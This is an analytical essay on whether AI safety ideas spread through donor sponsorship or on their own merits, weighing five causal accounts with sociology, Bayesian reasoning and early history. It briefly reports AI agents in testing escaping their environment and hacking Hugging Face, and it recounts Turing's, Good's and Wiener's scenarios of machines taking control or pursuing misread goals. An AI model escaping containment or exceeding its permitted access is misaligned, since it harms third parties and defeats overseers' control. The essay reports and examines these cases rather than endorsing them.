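# Did elite sponsorship or their own merits spread the ideas of AI safety?

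## What is in dispute, and who says what

AI safety is both a field of research and a political cause. Its central claims are that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and that work to prevent this should start now. Adherents use "existential risk" to mean a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They disagree widely about how large the risk is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the most pessimistic. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the subject of The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they argue that life on Earth will end if companies build AI that is smarter than humans at everything.

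Yudkowsky's writing also gave rise to the rationalists, an online community centred on the site LessWrong, whose members have debated AI risk since the 2000s. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose how to do the most good, instead goes back to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives far away. An AFP explainer in The Standard describes what followed. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to found GiveWell, which compares charities by their results. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. EA took up AI later, partly through longtermism (the view that protecting future generations is a top moral priority)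 and partly through the rationalists, with whom it shares many members.

A few very rich donors pay for much of the AI safety work. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. They have given more than $4 billion in all, but the largest share has gone to global health. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other long-standing patron. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly the most visible donor, until the exchange collapsed in 2022. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

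### How the quarrel reached the front pages

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, on 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, citing the break-in as his reason. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. These dates come from *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. The article alleges that the whole sequence was staged, a charge that needs separate examination.

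On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 100 million views. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the government and the leading companies to agree on limits to the speed of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed it within hours.

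The administration responded the following Monday, when President Trump declared that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he phoned a live podcast event, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put him on speaker. Trump told the audience, "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world," and called the whole thing a hoax. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety grew out of a "dystopian" ideology. Peter Singer wrote in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he at first took the slogan for satire. The slogan was part of a wider effort, and Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the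 Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that officials were deliberately casting effective altruists as the enemy.

A week later a memo against EA began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, obtained a copy. Later press reports called it "a White House memo", but its author, a political adviser to Trump, does not work there. He wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" (some effective altruists worry about the suffering of farmed shrimp). He named Amodei and Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the network's builders. Daniela is married to Karnofsky, the GiveWell founder, who was once Amodei's roommate. The memo called these ties "The Anthropic knot". Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists, but the ties are real, and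 the company's denials are partly meant to distance it from a damaged name.

Some critics outside the administration said the campaign diverted attention from the public's own growing worry about AI, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The movement's leaders were still responding to the campaign in November. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health had for years received much more of the money (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

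### Five accounts of why the ideas spread

People in this dispute make at least five different causal claims, often two or three at once, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

The boldest is the invention account, which holds that AI companies or other powerful interests made up the ideas for their own benefit. Careful defenders of it are harder to find than critics. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that the talk of a "corporate PR stunt" was "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades, to well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (transcript on openparliament.ca). Trump's "hoax" belongs here if taken literally. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still advises him, comes close to this account. He holds that public distrust of AI is the product of a $1 billion plot by a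 "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires, as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune. A month earlier he had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in a post that Quartz covered in *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or some firms in it, shapes the rules to its own advantage.

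Read closely, Sacks is mostly claiming that existing ideas owe their influence to donors' money and connections. Both of his charges could be true even if nobody made the fears up. A billionaire can pay to spread an idea he found in a book, and a company can exploit a fear its founders share.

The Stanford Review has made that case in the most detail. Its writers accept that the Hugging Face break-in happened and call it a "standalone cybersecurity incident". They allege that a network of political committees, philanthropies, research groups and advocacy organisations, tied together by EA money and friendships, used the break-in, the employee letter and Coxon's resignation to create demand for a slowdown. Other writers on the right apply the same reasoning to other institutions. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* describes paid campus organisers and says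 EA's rise among students "has also been engineered". The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes a fellowship, funded by EA-linked donors, that places reporters at Bloomberg, the Guardian and elsewhere and pays their salaries.

Some writers on the left also argue that wealthy sponsors amplified these ideas. One, in The New Republic, attributed the rise of effective altruism (EA) "in no small part" to the patronage of Silicon Valley titans, who the writer said liked a philosophy that excused their fortunes. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, groups EA, rationalism and longtermism with four older techno-utopian movements and traces all seven to twentieth-century eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that the same ideology, backed by billionaires, drives both the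 race to build human-level AI and the fear of it, and that the language of safety helps the builders escape accountability for harm they are doing now. The point about accountability concerns how powerful people use the ideas rather than how the ideas spread.

The uptake account holds that powerful interests adopted existing ideas selectively, in the versions that suited them. Its clearest statement is Kayser-Bril (2026), *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin. The article at first suggests a stronger claim, comparing AI executives with the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953 and decided to call for more research instead of fighting the science head-on. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives hit on the opposite trick. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination,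 deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act, and talk of extinction made these issues look minor. By that September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the extinction warning and, seconds later, praising the industry's voluntary rules. But in his last paragraph Kayser-Bril sets aside the idea of a secret meeting and writes that the executives more likely "saw the power" of an existing narrative "and pushed ahead".

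Part of his evidence is that several executives, including Musk, called for a moratorium in March 2023 and then did not observe one. This is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. Krueger offered the Canadian parliamentarians another reading of the same conduct, in which the heads of the companies are frightened of what they are a few years from building, would like somebody to stop the race, and do not believe anybody will. A person in that position would also sign the letter and keep working. Deciding between the two readings requires a record of what the companies did when a binding rule was proposed.

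Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts and has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field, argues for the merit account, in which the ideas spread because their arguments persuaded people, and money followed. She draws on her own diary to answer the invention account in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a post on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. In 2009, "still not very convinced", she went to stay with the people who worried about AI, about twenty of them locally, and argued with them for months. DeepMind did not yet exist, and OpenAI and Anthropic would not be founded for another six and twelve years. In 2013 she watched an EA gathering debate whether poverty, animals or extinction deserved priority, and by the end the audience had moved towards extinction. Her evidence is close to decisive against the claim that chief executives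 invented the idea, but much weaker against amplification or uptake. One reader commented that the idea was obviously not invented for hype, but wrote "I can't immediately say no!" about whether companies use it for hype.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who wrote the AI industry book *Obsolete*, takes up that second question. In a comment thread on his newsletter, also called Obsolete, he repeats his argument that executives tone down their talk of extinction as their companies grow. If the talk were mainly a sales device, one would expect bigger companies to do more of it. He concedes that the hype story is strongest for the top three AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lovely therefore rejects the claim that companies invented the fear and doubts that their use of it explains much, but he doesn't claim that nobody in the industry has ever profited from it.

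Both sides can overlook the events account, on which visible progress in AI and visible accidents spread the ideas more than argument or money did. When Lieu introduced his bill, he said the danger "is no longer theoretical". A similar shift happened inside the Trump administration months before the Hugging Face affair. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how Trump's officials had commonly thought the fears overstated; Vice President JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety". Then Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public, and by May 2026 the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change to a threshold that no administration could "afford to ignore". No one has shown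 that these officials had been reading rationalist blogs. But such events come with someone's interpretation, and Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, and its account of why, were part of how the officials came to see the danger.

### The same sponsors, different beneficiaries

Critics on the left and the right both say that a small circle of technology billionaires bought influence for a strange set of ideas, and both name Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. The two sides disagree about whom the spending was meant to benefit.

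Sacks says Anthropic benefits from rules that smaller firms cannot afford, and he blames the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurts startups. Trump says China benefits. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, likened AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, with an enlightened few restraining everybody else for their own good. On the left, Kayser-Bril says AI companies as a group benefit through weaker regulation, while The New Republic says the ultra-rich in general benefit. In 2024 the socialist magazine Jacobin complained, in *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, that EA think tanks had used their access to the Biden White House to push a hawkish line against Beijing.

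Some of these charges contradict each other. Sacks thinks that fear of AI produces too much regulation, and Kayser-Bril thinks it produces too little. Jacobin accuses effective altruists of provoking China, whereas Trump accuses them of helping it. A few of these charges can be reconciled if different donors wanted different things, or if a plan misfired. But almost any policy on AI will enrich someone, so the fact that someone gains is weak evidence of why the idea spread. The same caution applies to the critics. Sacks's venture firm holds stakes in many AI startups, and Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* describes officials who privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. That gives him a motive but doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

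The camps also don't divide neatly by party. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that in May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including Steve Bannon, asked the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, have pressed for more scrutiny of AI against Sacks's advice. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to focusing only on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in all areas).

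### What "on their own merits" means

Someone who says that AI safety ideas spread on their merits may mean that they spread because they are true or because they are persuasive. These are different claims, since people sometimes reject true ideas and accept false ones. For decades, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's broadly correct theory that continents move. For much of the eighteenth century, able chemists were convinced, on the evidence they had, by the false theory that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston.

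For a causal question, an idea's merit is the power of its arguments and evidence to persuade competent people who gain nothing by agreeing. The condition about gain excludes a researcher whose salary depends on a grant from Coefficient Giving. He may be sincere, but his agreement is poor evidence of what the arguments can do on their own. The condition about competence addresses Kayser-Bril's suggestion that the extinction story owes its appeal to *Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and that politicians found it easier to relate to than statistical bias. If he is right, the idea spread among those politicians because it was vivid, rather than because of sponsorship or the strength of its arguments.

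An idea with merit in this sense is more likely to be true, though not certain to be, because knowledgeable people with no stake in the answer are harder to convince of something false. Sponsorship is even weaker evidence, because donors can pay to spread true or false ideas. A complete record of their grants would not show whether advanced AI is dangerous.

A person's view of the danger does not determine their view of how the ideas spread. Ben Landau-Taylor thinks the AI safety movement has only sped up the technology it fears, but in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) he describes its ideas as spreading from the bottom up, through debates among academics and "internet denizens" that gained intellectual influence over time. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP met at an EA conference in New York, at first found EA's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting"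 and now thinks he was "totally wrong". But he said that without EA's pioneers, nobody would take the issue very seriously even today.

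## What each account predicts

How a belief spread does not settle whether it is true, though people often treat it as a reason to reject the belief. Logicians call this mistake the genetic fallacy. Someone commits it by concluding that AI is safe because donors paid for the conferences and fellowships where students learned to fear it, or that AI must be dangerous because the first people to worry about it were obscure and sincere. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who claimed to have found the ring structure of benzene in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. The dream was not evidence for or against the ring, so chemists still had to test for it.

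### When origins matter

Bad origins rarely show that a belief is false. Klement (2002) observed in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that someone who takes his opinions from a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, will still be right about half the time. To show that a belief is probably false because of its origin, a critic would need to show that it came from a process that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. A donor who funded only mistaken ideas would be such a process, but no one accuses Moskovitz of doing so.

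The origins of a belief do matter to one common kind of argument. Klement describes people who conclude that a belief is true because its truth seems to them the best explanation for why somebody holds it. Some of the public arguments for AI safety take this form. One is that so many employees of AI companies would not have signed *Pacing the Frontier* unless they had seen something alarming at work. A critic can offer another explanation for the signatures, such as pressure from colleagues. If that explanation is better, this argument fails, but the danger may still be real and the other arguments for it are no weaker.

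Philosophers have the same dispute about religion. On one theory, people believe in gods because human minds are too quick to assume that somebody caused a rustle in the leaves. Researchers often add that the theory has no bearing on whether gods exist. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) attributes this disclaimer to politeness. But if human minds would have produced the belief with or without gods, people's belief is no evidence of gods. In the same way, if donors' money would have produced just as many worried experts whether or not AI was dangerous, the number of worried experts is no evidence about AI.

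Money usually has a weaker effect than that, and how much to discount a witness's testimony depends on what he would have said without the money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert with nothing to gain would warn of danger with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so his warning should multiply a listener's odds (the probability that the danger is real divided by the probability that it isn't) by four. An expert whose salary depends on the warning might give it with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a ratio of only 1.5. If an expert would give the warning in any case, the ratio is 1 and his warning should not change the listener's odds.

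Medical researchers have measured how sponsorship relates to what experts report. In 2012 a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined 48 studies and found industry-funded research 1.32 times as likely as other research to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44). *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports these figures and gives as a possible explanation that some sponsored researchers drew conclusions their data did not justify. In surgery, five of eleven studies found an association with sponsorship. A later analysis, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, covered 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Companies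 may prefer to test drugs they expect to work, so bias need not account for the whole gap. These differences justify giving sponsored experts less weight but not ignoring them, and they may not carry over from drug companies to philanthropists.

The discount applies to testimony. When a writer sets out an argument in full, readers can check the reasoning without knowing who paid for it, though they may have to take some premises on trust, such as a company's report of what its model did in a private test. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009) presents a Bayesian treatment in which an argument's content and the reliability of its source interact to determine its strength.

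Most people who form a view about AI cannot check the technical arguments, so the source matters a great deal to them. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on the rationalists' own site, LessWrong, makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue. People could never search all the possibilities it searches, but they trust its moves because they understand the program that does the searching. A senator who relies on AI researchers cannot check their work either, and she knows much less about how they reached their conclusions, so she can reasonably ask who pays them.

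### The same questions for believers and sceptics

Each side tends to attribute the other's beliefs to money, but not its own. Sacks presumably thinks his confidence comes from the facts, while his opponents think their fear comes from the arguments.

David Bloor, a founder of the Edinburgh school in the sociology of science, complained in 1976 that scholars explained beliefs they thought true by reason and evidence, and looked for social causes only when they thought somebody had made a mistake. He proposed instead the symmetry principle, under which "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs". It is one of four tenets of what he named the strong programme. Another requires sociologists to apply their explanations to sociology itself. *The 'strong programme' and scientific anti-realism*, a set of slides for the university course SOCI 325, quotes all four, including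 Bloor's remark that beliefs also have causes that aren't social.

Bloor wanted "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, he said in *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007). Some critics took him to mean that all beliefs are equally valid, or that evidence has no influence on scientists, and he called the claim about evidence a "completely indefensible" reading. The philosopher Larry Laudan had proposed nearly the opposite rule in 1977, that sociologists should explain a belief only if its rational merits cannot explain it. Laudan's rule is of little use in this dispute, because each side is sure that rational merits explain its own view.

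Freedman (2005) makes a better objection to Bloor in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*. She agrees with him that societies make their own standards of rationality, but argues that weighing a belief against those standards is a different type of cause from a grudge or a mind-altering drug. This matters here because a sociologist who classed both money and argument as "social causes" could not test the merit account.

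In a workable version of symmetry, researchers therefore consider persuasion, pay, peer pressure and direct experience separately, and look for each among both believers and sceptics. Symmetry also applies to the five accounts themselves. For example, the claim that donors manufactured the fear of AI also has powerful sponsors, including officials in the Trump administration.

### How intellectual movements succeed

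In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) drew on successful and failed movements to ask when new ideas gain followers, prestige and a secure institutional home. They study any group that pursues an intellectual programme together against resistance from other scholars, a description that fits early AI safety well.

They offer four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals are unhappy with the main tendencies in their field. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as jobs, prestige and research funding. It also needs places where members can have sustained contact with possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, retreats and university departments. Finally, members have to frame their ideas to match the concerns of the people they hope to win over. Understanding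 Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) illustrates framing with Germany between the wars, where a few reactionary authors expressed a widespread pessimism and seem to have changed the course of social science.

On this theory, any successful movement would have the grants, paid campus organisers and carefully chosen language that critics find in AI safety. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), Frickel calls the common belief that the best new ideas drive science "largely mistaken". He thinks good ideas are necessary, but that they win when their champions build alliances. In his example, climate scientists had the better evidence, but opponents of climate policy organised first and blocked much of it in the United States, so the scientists had to organise as well.

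The interview appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. So by 2014 people inside the movement were studying how intellectual movements win. Critics could fairly cite this as a sign of deliberate organising. It is weak evidence about motive, since a sincere believer would want to know how movements win as much as a cynical promoter would.

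The first proposition is harder to fit to the merit account. If the ideas began among a few obscure people, as Grace remembers, they lacked the discontent among high-status people that usually helps a movement to emerge. That would make AI safety an unusual case but still a possible one, because the propositions concern only what makes success more or less likely.

Understanding Society objects that Frickel and Gross list conditions that favour a movement's success but say much less about how those conditions lead to it. This gap matters here because money could help AI safety ideas spread in several ways. A grant might let a writer keep working on something he already believed, or bring a student into a room with a persuasive speaker. In both cases, people still have to find the arguments convincing. A grant might also make it risky for a researcher to voice doubts, and then the idea would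 appear to gain support without convincing anyone. Evidence that a movement received money does not show which of these happened.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies can also gain from a cause they did nothing to create. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard account of this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He began reviewing proposed federal regulations for the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, and expected the affected industries to welcome his efforts to cut costs. Instead, he recalled, some industry representatives feared that he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays because those laws shut their legal competitors. Baptists campaigned for the same laws because they objected to drinking.

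Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* made the theory easier to test by adding that bootleggers usually care more about the details of a rule than the principle behind it. They would never support a ban on drinking on Sundays, although Baptists might. Yandle's favourite modern case was the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because the rule removed the advantage of cleaner western coal. In another case, the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land to protect the northern spotted owl. The same protections closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers and drove up the price of timber, and the company's quarterly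 profit rose by 81%.

The theory makes Sacks's charge of regulatory capture in AI testable. A company that wanted protection from rivals would favour rules that impose fixed costs startups cannot bear and exempt products already on sale. It would resist a cap on its own largest training runs, even if its public warnings implied that one was necessary. If, as Kayser-Bril charges, companies talk about extinction to escape regulation, they would instead welcome the talk and oppose binding rules of every kind.

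Motives are hard to infer, even from an act that requires sacrifice. In 1998 the oil company Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed the Kyoto climate treaty. Friends of the Earth credited public pressure, while Yandle pointed to Shell's natural gas business, which stood to gain if the treaty made coal more expensive. Both explanations could be true.

The theory also explains laws better than it explains beliefs. The Baptists' disapproval of alcohol did not come from the bootleggers. So even if AI regulation perfectly fit one company's interests, that would support the uptake account but would not explain where the fear of AI came from.

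### Five accounts, five kinds of evidence

The table lists what we should expect to find if each account were the main explanation. A funding shock is a large, sudden change in the supply of money that is unrelated to the quality of the arguments, such as the collapse of FTX in 2022. Incumbents are the companies that already lead the industry. The unsponsored are people whose pay and prospects do not depend on AI companies or AI safety donors.

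| Account | Order of events | Direction of persuasion | Response to funding shocks | Incumbents' lobbying | Belief among the unsponsored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Companies or other powerful interests state the ideas first | Sponsors recruit researchers and writers | The ideas fade once sponsors stop paying | For rules or delays that serve the inventors | Rare, except where company publicity has reached |
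| Amplification | The ideas exist for years on the margins and take off after large grants | A few writers persuade donors, whose money brings the ideas to everyone else | Recruitment and attention rise and fall with the money | No firm prediction, since donors may want different things from companies | Low where no funded group has been active |
| Uptake | The ideas exist first, and companies adopt them when they become useful | Believers supply the ideas, and companies choose among them | Little change in the ideas, but companies may change which version they promote | For convenient details or voluntary rules, against rules that bind them | Possibly common, but often in versions that companies do not promote |
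| Merit | Arguments come first, then converts, then money | Obscure people persuade prominent ones, and donors change their minds before they give | Organisations shrink after a cut, but their members go on believing | Companies whose leaders believe the warnings accept some rules that cost them | Common among competent people who have studied the arguments |
| Events | Belief jumps after new models and accidents | People draw conclusions from what they see | Little effect | Positions change after incidents | Rises at the same time as belief among the sponsored |

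The immediate effects of a funding cut do little to show which account is true. Researchers need salaries, so under either account organisations shrink when they lose a donor. And even people convinced by a paid campaign would not change their minds as soon as the money ran out. More useful evidence is whether recruitment slows, and whether people who lose their grants keep defending the ideas.

Correlations between grants and beliefs are also ambiguous, because donors look for people who already agree with them. Evidence that a researcher worried about AI before applying for a grant supports the merit account. Worry that began only after the grant supports the amplification account, but less strongly, because the grant may have given the researcher time to study the question properly.

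The last column comes closest to a direct test of merit, but it may not fully separate merit from sponsorship. A reader whom nobody pays may have met the ideas in an article by a journalist whose salary came from an EA-linked fellowship. If the argument convinced that reader, money and merit both contributed, because sponsors paid for the reader's exposure to the argument but not for their agreement.

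### An illustrative calculation: arguments older than their patrons

Suppose someone finds that writers published the main arguments for AI safety decades before any patron supported them. A reader can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much this discovery should change their mind. They multiply the probability they gave each account beforehand by the probability of the discovery if that account were true, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

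This illustrative calculation considers only the invention, amplification and merit accounts, each with a starting probability of one third. Such early publications would be very surprising under the invention account, so their probability is set at 0.01. It is not zero because a company might have devised the same idea without knowing about the old papers. Early publications would be expected under the other two accounts, so their probability is set at 0.9 under each.

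The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out, and the probability of the invention account becomes 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.9 + 0.9), or about 0.6%. The amplification and merit accounts are each at about 49.7%. The discovery therefore almost rules out the invention account but gives no reason to favor either of the other two over the other.

The same holds for other starting probabilities. Someone who began with 60% on amplification and 20% on each of the others would end with about 75% on amplification, 25% on merit and 0.3% on invention. They would still think amplification three times as likely as merit, as they did before the discovery. Grace's memories of 2009 don't help decide between those two accounts either.

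Evidence separates amplification from merit only if it is more likely under one account than the other. Suppose a survey found widespread worry among experts whom no funded group had ever reached. If that result were three times as likely under the merit account, it would shift even odds to three to one in favor of merit.

### An illustrative calculation: how much was due to money

In the Bayesian example, one account has to be the whole explanation. Yandle thought political causes seldom work that way. Neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough on their own, he wrote: "It takes both." If the same is true of AI safety ideas, it is hard even to say what share of their success is due to money.

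Suppose that one could score the spread of an idea, and that the scores came out as follows. These numbers are also illustrative.

| | Weak arguments | Good arguments |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 5 | 10 |
| Money | 10 | 60 |

With both money and good arguments, the idea scores 60, which is 55 points above the baseline of 5. Money's share of those 55 points depends on which is added first. Adding money first raises the score from 5 to 10, so money contributes 5 points and the arguments contribute the other 50. Adding the arguments first also raises the score from 5 to 10, so the arguments contribute 5 points and money contributes 50.

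Both calculations are correct. Most of the rise comes from the combination, and whichever cause is counted second gets the credit for it. A critic can truthfully say that the idea would have lost 50 of its 60 points without the donors, and a defender can say the same about the arguments. These claims add up to 100 points, although the whole rise was only 55, because both include the points that came from the combination.

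The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing such gains by averaging each cause's contribution over every possible order. Money contributes 5 in one order and 50 in the other, an average of 27.5. The arguments also get 27.5, so the two shares add up to the total gain of 55. This is a reasonable rule for sharing credit, but it does not reveal a true share, because there is no single answer here to how much of the gain was due to money. There is a definite answer to how far the idea would have spread without money, which is 10.

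The ambiguity shrinks when one cause can do more by itself. If good arguments without money had scored 40 instead of 10, money would have contributed 5 or 20 points depending on the order, and the Shapley split would be 12.5 for money and 42.5 for the arguments. The most important number is therefore the score for good arguments without money. Nobody can observe it directly for AI safety, because donors did arrive, but the years before they came and the fate of other sponsored ideas give some indication of it.

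## Dates and documents: the ideas and their backers before 2015

Donors began funding work on AI risk in 2000. By then the main arguments had been in print for decades, and the fear behind them was more than a century old. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote to a local newspaper that people were creating their own successors and would one day become the inferior race. He was playing with Darwin's theory, and computers did not exist yet. But Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two of the first mathematicians to apply the idea to computers, both cited him.

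### Turing, Good and Wiener

Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science before the war, gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) for The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He argued that once machines could think they would soon outstrip humans, and that people should therefore expect them to take control at some stage. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of Turing's warnings from 1951, that even if turning off the power "at strategic moments" worked as a remedy, people would feel "greatly humbled".

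Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes, supplied the argument that most later writers start from. He is best known for a 1965 paper, but he had already made the argument in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, published the following June. Good (1959) reasoned that a capable enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one, and that this would set off an "explosion". Machines would take over all the problems of science, and the result would be either Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He told his audience that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He also favoured work on ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

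Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument in the form people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good opens the paper with a less quoted claim, that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world (at least £100 billion, by one estimate), though he conceded that the value might be negative. Good wanted the machine built, so he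 is unlikely to have been part of a scheme to frighten the public.

Wiener, a professor at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*, grew out of a lecture he gave in December 1959. In it, he worried about machines that were fast and took their instructions literally. People might understand what such a machine was doing only after it had finished, and it would pursue the goal they gave it even if they had meant something else. His argument did not rely on machines being cleverer than humans, though checkers programs that learned from experience could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should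 have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine, trained on war games with badly chosen rules for victory, that wins on points at the cost of national survival.

Good and Wiener spoke about a year apart and made different arguments, so these look like separate discoveries. Good's 1965 bibliography has more than a hundred entries, and none is by Wiener. For the intelligence explosion, Good refers readers only to his own earlier writing, beginning with a 1951 book review. The bibliography also omits Turing, but Good had worked beside him, so it would be rash to call Good's ideas independent of his. Good and Turing also had friends in common. Good's paper cites a private remark made in 1946 by Max Newman, a regular on Turing's radio panel.

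When able people with nothing to gain reach similar conclusions separately, that is some evidence that the arguments have force. The evidence is weaker here because they had been reading the same kind of story. The debt to Butler is one sign of this. Good also found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, so he evidently knew it from there. In 1935, John W. Campbell's story *The Machine* had described a thinking machine that improved itself faster and faster. The idea may have appealed to people early on partly because it made a good plot.

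All of these men had prestige. Wiener held a chair at MIT and published in *Science*, Turing spoke on the BBC, and IBM issued Good's lecture as a research report. IBM's role is weak evidence for the invention account, even though the company sold computers, because Good traced the point to his own 1951 review and a talk that mentions human extermination would be a poor way to promote them. These institutions were supporting mathematicians and scientists who had this worry among their other ideas. Money for AI itself went to people who promised results. In his IBM lecture, Good remarked drily that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had chosen a good name for his artificial neural network, the perceptron, and had obtained enough publicity to bring in a grant of $100,000.

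Almost nobody took up the warnings. In 1970 Good proposed an association to discuss the implications of superintelligent machines, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Nobody founded one for two decades. This counts against the simplest form of the merit account, because eminent people had stated the arguments in prominent places without attracting a following. Part of the reason may be that the computers of the time were so weak, as the events account would suggest. It may also have mattered that nobody had a paid job thinking about the question. Both conditions held throughout the decades before 2000, so we cannot separate their effects in that period.

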